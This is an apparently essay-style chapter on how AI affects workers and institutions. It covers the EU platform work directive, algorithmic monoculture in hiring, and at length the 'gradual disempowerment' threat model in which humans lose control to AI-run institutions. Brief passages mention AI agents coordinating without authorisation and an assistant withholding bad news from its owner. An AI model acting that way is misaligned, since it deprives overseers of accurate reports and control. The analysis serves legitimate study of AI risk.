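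Platforms must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and they may not leave dismissals to an algorithm. Workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Platforms may not monitor private conversations, track off-duty workers or predict whether someone will join a union. They must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. This consultation is valuable because it lets workers influence a rule before anyone loses a job because of it.

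Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver survey reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Some others, including Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia, had adopted parts of it. A few days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour law.

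People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country turns it into law. A rider in Berlin may therefore have to wait for protection that a rider in Milan already has. The rules on algorithms also cover only platform work, so an ordinary warehouse employee would have to rely mainly on data protection and national labour law.

### Many employers, one model

Decisions can also become centralised when no single organisation controls them. If 50 employers each buy software built on the same model, they may judge applicants in nearly the same way. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field in a region that grows one variety of a crop.

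Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so about ten people get no offer. If all three use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, they reject the same 1,000 people, who get no offer. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, so none of them would notice a difference from its own records.

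A more accurate model may not solve the problem. A shared model that makes half as many mistakes still shuts out 500 qualified people, compared with ten under the less accurate independent judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that employers can be worse off too. In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the highest-ranked remaining person on a list that may be wrong, whereas an independent assessment might have found somebody the list undervalued. Each firm can have good reason to choose the more accurate algorithm even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

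However, human recruiters also often make the same mistakes as each other, since many share the same prejudices and look for the same universities. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) found that, in a model of a large job market, a common algorithm matches more applicants with their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, because the same algorithm judges them all. A shared mistake is also easier to correct everywhere, if somebody discovers it.

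Monoculture is a more serious problem the more alike the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, choosing among them at random would produce agreement about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from a different supplier may therefore give an employer less independence than it expects.

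Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and models that agree on test questions will not necessarily reject the same job applicants. Employers can also give the same model different instructions. But the result makes it risky to assume that competition between AI companies will produce varied judgements. Similarly, two AI systems on a committee may not provide two independent judgements.

### The tenant at work

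Suppose the tenant manages one of the chain's cafés, and software at headquarters assigns the café's shifts. The software gave her the month of overtime that later reduced her housing benefit. She used to arrange the rota with her staff, and would have refused the extra hours or spread them around. Now what customers buy affects her week more than what she wants. Headquarters could ask employees what they want and include their answers in the calculation, and it might satisfy more of their wishes than she could by hand. But employees would have influence only as long as headquarters chose to ask them.

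She may find a decision harder to understand when the reason for it lies outside her café. For example, the software might move two of her staff to another branch because a football match has been announced nearby. This makes sense from headquarters, which is what a large λ means, but she sees only an unexplained gap in the rota. A short message about the match would be enough to explain it.

The chain's goals were never hers, so she loses less authorship than it may seem. But she does lose room for small purposes of her own, such as keeping a table free for a pensioner who comes in every morning. In a public office, centralisation can even strengthen authorship, because voters' representatives set the goals and local officials can no longer replace those goals with their own. The Dutch clerk who gave girls smaller grants, for example, was using his discretion to do something nobody had voted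 for.

Central control serves her worst when a decision needs to be reversed. The headquarters can withdraw a bad rule from every café in an hour, but she can't withdraw it from even one. Finding another job helps less if other employers use similar software. After ten years, the headquarters may also have trouble giving up the system, because the managers who knew how to run a café without it will have left or forgotten how.

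### Bargaining or central control?

Coase's account of the firm explains why AI could lead to either more bargaining or more central control. Suppose a chain employs its own cleaners because managing them costs 8, while finding and supervising a contractor would cost 10. If AI cuts the cost of managing staff to 4 and the cost of using a contractor to 2, the chain will switch to contractors. If AI cuts them to 2 and 4 instead, the chain will keep its own staff. Both costs fall in either case, so knowing that AI makes coordination cheaper is not enough to predict which scenario will happen.

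The evidence from retail suggests that AI will move decisions to the centre. This is also more likely because a headquarters can introduce AI by order, while coordination through many small bargains needs courts, identity checks and agents that people trust. But most of the retail evidence comes from older technology, and the idea that AI agents will make outside contracts much cheaper has hardly been tested beyond small experiments and procurement systems such as Walmart's.

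Delivery platforms suggest that many small bargains and central control may arrive together. A rider can accept or refuse each order, but the company's software chooses which orders he sees, sets the price and ranks him for the next one. AI agents for tenants and landlords could work in much the same way, especially if most of them run on two or three models whose makers decide what counts as a reasonable offer. A tenant could test which scenario she is in by refusing an offer and seeing whether someone who decides differently makes her another.

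## Scenario: institutions that no longer need people

Refusing an offer gives people power only if the other side needs something from them. A delivery platform that runs out of riders has to pay more, and a council whose staff walk out can't send out benefits. People would keep some of this power under easy bargaining or central control, because institutions would still depend partly on their work. If AI systems did nearly all the work, institutions could carry on without people's cooperation and would have less reason to give them what they want.

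### The argument in six claims

The fullest version of this worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that doesn't require any AI system to seize power or even to want it. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument makes six claims:

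1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning the rewards.
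5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit steering is deliberate, as when a shopper boycotts a company or a voter removes a mayor. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it. A tax office hires its staff from the population it taxes, so thousands of officials with savings of their own would have to carry out an order to confiscate everybody's savings. Kulveit and colleagues think most steering is implicit, and that people overlook implicit steering because no society has ever been without it.

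Parts of the argument are older. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make institutions better at achieving what they can measure, at the expense of what people care about. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, and eventually have no commercial reason to protect people. Critch later gave a personal estimate of about 50% for the chance that humanity will die out after gradually ceding control to AI.

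### How the pressure spreads

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Most people earn money by being useful to others and influence what the economy produces by spending it. If companies can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, with no minimum wage or payroll tax, wages stop being a reliable source of income. The change can begin before the technology is ready. A student who expects software to translate contracts by the time she graduates won't train as a translator, so law firms find fewer translators and buy the software sooner.

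States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, with automated police, would have less to fear from its citizens and could detect a protest before it grew.

Beliefs and customs have so far needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and spread ideas without relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could imitate Sydney when given a few lines of instruction. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because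 machines could easily reproduce it.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to common objections, Kulveit says that people tend to answer a worry about one system by relying on another. They expect the state to fix the economy, culture to keep the state accountable, and economic or political reforms to fix culture. He finds each answer reasonable alone, but thinks they fail together because all three systems would need people less. For example, if people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

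People could live comfortably in this scenario even as their share of control shrinks. Suppose people direct 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people direct 100, they have 43% more than before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states around them.

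Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. A household's income might rise from 100 to 150 while AI companies' demand for land and electricity raises its rent and heating costs from 40 to 160. Meanwhile, films, games and advice might cost almost nothing, so average prices might not reveal the problem.

### Has dependence kept institutions in line?

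Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence for implicit steering is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions people build while they have leverage can outlast some loss of it. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its experience falls far short of the full scenario.

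History gives mixed support to the idea that people gain the vote when armies need them. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after many who lacked it had fought in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men too young to vote. But women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in an army. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) explained many extensions of the vote as concessions by elites who feared revolution. On that account, people gained the vote because they could cause trouble, and automated police would also weaken that ability.

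The strongest evidence against the theory comes from societies that depended completely on people and still treated them terribly. Plantation owners in the American South could not have grown cotton without slaves. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work but can't vote for the government. A state that needs capable citizens may also respond by shaping them. Kulveit and colleagues cite public schooling as a product of the state's dependence on its citizens, yet Agustina Paglayan, whose research they also cite, argues that governments often expanded schooling after internal conflict to teach obedience.

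Dependence therefore seems to protect people only when they can withhold what an institution needs, by striking, resigning or refusing to pay. This narrows the argument, but its central worry remains, because withholding work gives people no leverage over an institution that no longer needs it.

Retired people are a more hopeful example. Most no longer work, but European states spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. Retired people can vote, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them too. In a society where hardly anyone worked, pensioners might still have the vote, but they would lose the support of people with economic power of their own.

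### Would the owners of AI lose control?

Some critics think the scenario would leave a few people in charge rather than AI. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader argued that the slow loss of human control would be implausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. The reader still worried that some people would use such systems to seize power from everyone else. Another reader compared the owners of AI to shareholders, who often know little about their companies' daily work but still benefit from the profits.

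Competition can limit an owner's control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't. A chief executive who dislikes where her industry is going can change her own company, but she may then lose customers to rivals that haven't changed. Ownership also offers less protection when new sources of wealth appear. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

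The aristocrats lost out to other people, though, and many stayed rich. An investor today can also buy a small share of nearly every large company, which the aristocrats couldn't do. The example is therefore better evidence that one group of owners can replace another than that owners in general will lose control.

Kulveit replies that the most capable AI systems are more likely to serve the companies and governments that build them. People who expect an aligned AI to look after them often picture one that represents them personally. By the time the most capable systems become superhuman, weaker AI will already have changed how companies and governments make decisions and how much they need people.

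A person's wishes can also conflict. An owner may want her company to do well in 20 years and also want not to hear bad news today. An assistant that withholds bad news is obeying her, but she may still end up with a result she hates. Owners also can't assume that they will control thousands of agents as reliably as one, because groups of AI agents coordinated without authorisation in 2026.

The case that a few owners would gain power at most people's expense is stronger than the case that everyone would lose power. The tenant, who owns no shares, might hardly notice the difference in daily life. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy, because breaking up a company or spreading its shares more widely would help against powerful owners but not against a system that nobody controls.

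Citizens could lose leverage long before either outcome. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that this would happen however well developers align their models, and that it doesn't require full automation. For example, once anybody can produce a well-argued public comment or cover letter in a minute, it no longer shows how much the writer cares. Officials may then misjudge what the public wants, even if every comment comes from a real resident.

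### Would people notice and resist?

A slow change can be hard to recognise, especially if its early effects are good. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged the technology by their pay would be most reassured just before wages collapsed. Each step may also look sensible by itself, as when a hospital automates its rota or a ministry uses software to draft a regulation.

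Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would be unlikely to put up with this. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for treating technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. Both scenarios, he says, include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken voters, which leads to worse policy and more job losses. He points out that job losses can also produce strikes, new parties and stricter laws, which slow the process down.

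Jedlička draws on an idea from sociology, that people act on their interpretation of a situation. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction can also defeat itself, because people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise to stop it. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" when the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI development before that AI exists. He doubts every country would react the same way. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems, so he expects several paths instead of one worldwide decline.

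Kulveit and colleagues discuss political responses and say that people can still intervene, so Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive their scenario is. But he is right that they give little attention to conflict. They mention protest and revolution mainly to explain how an automated security force could defeat them, and say much less about what people might do before such a force exists.

His historical examples also raise a difficulty, because the movements that achieved more did so partly because employers needed their members. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. Later movements, whose members the factories needed, achieved more. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days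 and won limits on the use of AI, including a rule that companies can't make a writer use it. The writers won through implicit steering, since the studios couldn't yet do without them.

Timing is therefore central to the dispute. People who organise while institutions still need them may win laws that protect them later, but if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may have little left to withhold. The writers acted early, which supports Jedlička, but they were well organised and could see exactly which jobs were at risk. A council's clerks may never have such a clear moment to act, because their posts disappear one at a time as people retire.

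Jedlička also cites hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, though he thinks current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The calls for slower AI development in 2026 are better evidence that people can recognise a danger in advance. But calling for a slowdown is easy, while a company that slows down alone may lose customers. The resistance so far suggests that some people would notice the danger, but it is weak evidence that noticing would be enough to prevent it.

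National differences have a similar limit. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence. States with high taxes and strong unions have prospered for decades alongside states with neither, so competition between countries is not always so harsh. But those states remained productive because their people worked, so their success is less reassuring if productivity no longer depends on workers.

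Jedlička concedes that resistance may fail, or even strengthen the existing order if a government crushes it. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Part of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore about how smoothly disempowerment would proceed, and it could still happen despite periods of unrest.

### What makes a handover hard to reverse

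*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They might lose these means because nobody knows how to do the work, nobody has the right to take it back, or removing the system would cost too much.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight suspicious tissue. It compares 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

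That drop is worrying, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of it. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would probably be easier to correct than a lost ability to recognize adenomas.

Some parts of a skill last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots in a simulator could still handle the controls fairly well by hand, but often had trouble tracking the plane's position or working out what had gone wrong. That second kind of skill is what matters for an official who is supposed to overrule a model.

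People can also fail to acquire a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils a chatbot for practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary version did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The effect on learning therefore depends partly on the system's design, but a company that sells quick answers has little reason to choose hints.

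An institution can lose the authority to make a decision even if its staff still have the skill. A council might employ ten people who can calculate housing benefit perfectly while a national law makes the model's figure binding. Parliament could change that law in a week if a majority wanted to. Regaining authority would be harder if the council had signed a long contract that gave the supplier control of the records. A council might also have the legal right to switch off a model but be unable to use that right because it has no other way to pay claimants.

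An automated system can become harder to remove even if it never changes. Suppose a council's 40 caseworkers used to handle 300 claims each per year, or 12,000 in total. After the council automates the work, applying becomes so easy that claims rise to 30,000 a year. Going back would take 100 caseworkers, but the council now has four, and colleges have stopped training new ones. The delay would hurt claimants who rely on weekly payments, so even a council that regretted the system might keep it.

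Jedlička illustrates this kind of lock-in with railways. Once companies have bought trains for one width of track, changing the width is expensive, even if another would be better. But lock-in can sometimes be undone. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days to match the rest of the country. They had prepared for months and had enough workers, and almost everyone expected to gain. A society trying to take work back from AI might have none of these advantages.

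### Measuring disempowerment

Anyone who wants to act early needs to know how far the process has gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). It keeps this rating separate from the probability that a loss will be permanent, which is useful because a society with a low score today may still have a good chance of recovering. But a single number can hide inequality. If the score is an average, a society where everyone scores 0.5 gets the same result as one where half the people score 1 and the rest score 0.

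*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more exact measure for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form, it is

disempowerment = value she could secure alone − value she can expect with the adviser.

Both values use the goals she had at the start. Suppose the tenant could originally have achieved a value of 70 by managing her affairs alone, and the adviser raises this to 80. Her disempowerment is −10, which means she has gained. If she comes to rely on the adviser and the expected value falls to 55, her disempowerment is 15. Because the baseline stays at what she could originally achieve, forgetting how to manage alone doesn't reduce her measured disempowerment.

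The model tests influence by covering the case where the person keeps her goals but loses the power to achieve them. It leaves out the case where the adviser changes her goals, so it doesn't test authorship. It also describes only one person and one adviser, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies.

Models of whole societies are much less developed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a path from AI with general capabilities to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford to live. This helps to show where someone might intervene, but it doesn't estimate how likely each step is. For armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests long-term studies might then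 detect disempowerment before its worst effects.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking practical signs, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of new laws. RAND's counts of who can decide would add a measure for voting bodies. Any of these signs can mislead on its own. For instance, the US government's measure of labour's share of income in non-farm businesses has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, and much of that fall came before today's language models. Laws can also become more complex because legislators want to protect more people.

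Conversations with chatbots could give another early sign. Sharma and colleagues think people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than with AI working alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects the assistants' values more than the humans' values, important work could drift from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. The low rates of severe disempowerment in their study suggest this is not yet common in consumer chats, but the study didn't measure what teams produce at work.

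### Slowing the process down

The most direct countermeasures would be laws that keep people involved. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue to support people's incomes and pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues admit that such rules usually sacrifice some economic value, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. For example, if requiring a human signature delays every loan by a day, a bank will look for someone who signs without reading. They therefore expect most of these rules to be stopgaps.

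Redistribution also depends on whoever controls the payments. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans were far from disempowered, since they still received a dividend and could vote the governor out. But an income that depends on a yearly political decision is less secure than a wage from an employer who needs the worker.

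Other proposals would strengthen human influence through faster democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without software, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. Each could backfire. For example, faster democratic procedures may give people less time to recover from a wave of AI-made propaganda. A delegate could help its user keep up with the systems around her, but she would get less practice at politics herself.

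Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest easier first steps, such as keeping records of how AI contributed to decisions and buying systems from several suppliers. Both would make it easier to take decisions back, but records help only if somebody reads them, and models from different suppliers may share the same faults.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests, which is more a goal than a method. The lack of a complete plan is less reason for despair than it may seem, because people had no complete plan for controlling industrial companies either. They built factory inspections, unions and competition law one at a time, though they did so while those companies needed people.

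### The tenant in twenty years

In this scenario, the tenant still lives in the same flat 20 years from now. She no longer has a job, but a national payment covers her rent and leaves her more to spend than her café wages did. The council's system calculates her benefits correctly and explains them clearly whenever she asks. She votes in every election. Nobody at the council could do the system's work, and hardly anyone at the national treasury could either.

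Her life goes well, and several of the tests show no obvious problem. She understands the decisions about her, at least as far as the system's explanations are accurate. Politicians still respond to votes, so she and her neighbours have influence. Authorship is harder to judge, because AI systems have written most of what she has read and watched for 20 years. If she wants exactly what the government offers, she may have a good government, or she may be like the contented ward, whose guardian shaped her wishes.

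She is most exposed when she needs a decision reversed. If the government cut her payment in half, she couldn't strike, and she pays too little tax for withholding it to matter. She could vote against the government, but the vote would protect her only if the people and systems that run the country accepted the result. If they could ignore the result at will, Pettit would call that domination.

This is the only one of the three scenarios in which people lose both their influence and the ability to reverse the arrangement. Residents who dislike their street's bargaining agents, or café staff who dislike their headquarters, still have leverage because somebody needs their cooperation. A town could check how much of this leverage it has left by asking what would stop if its residents and public employees refused to cooperate for a week. Today the buses, schools and hospitals would stop within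 hours.
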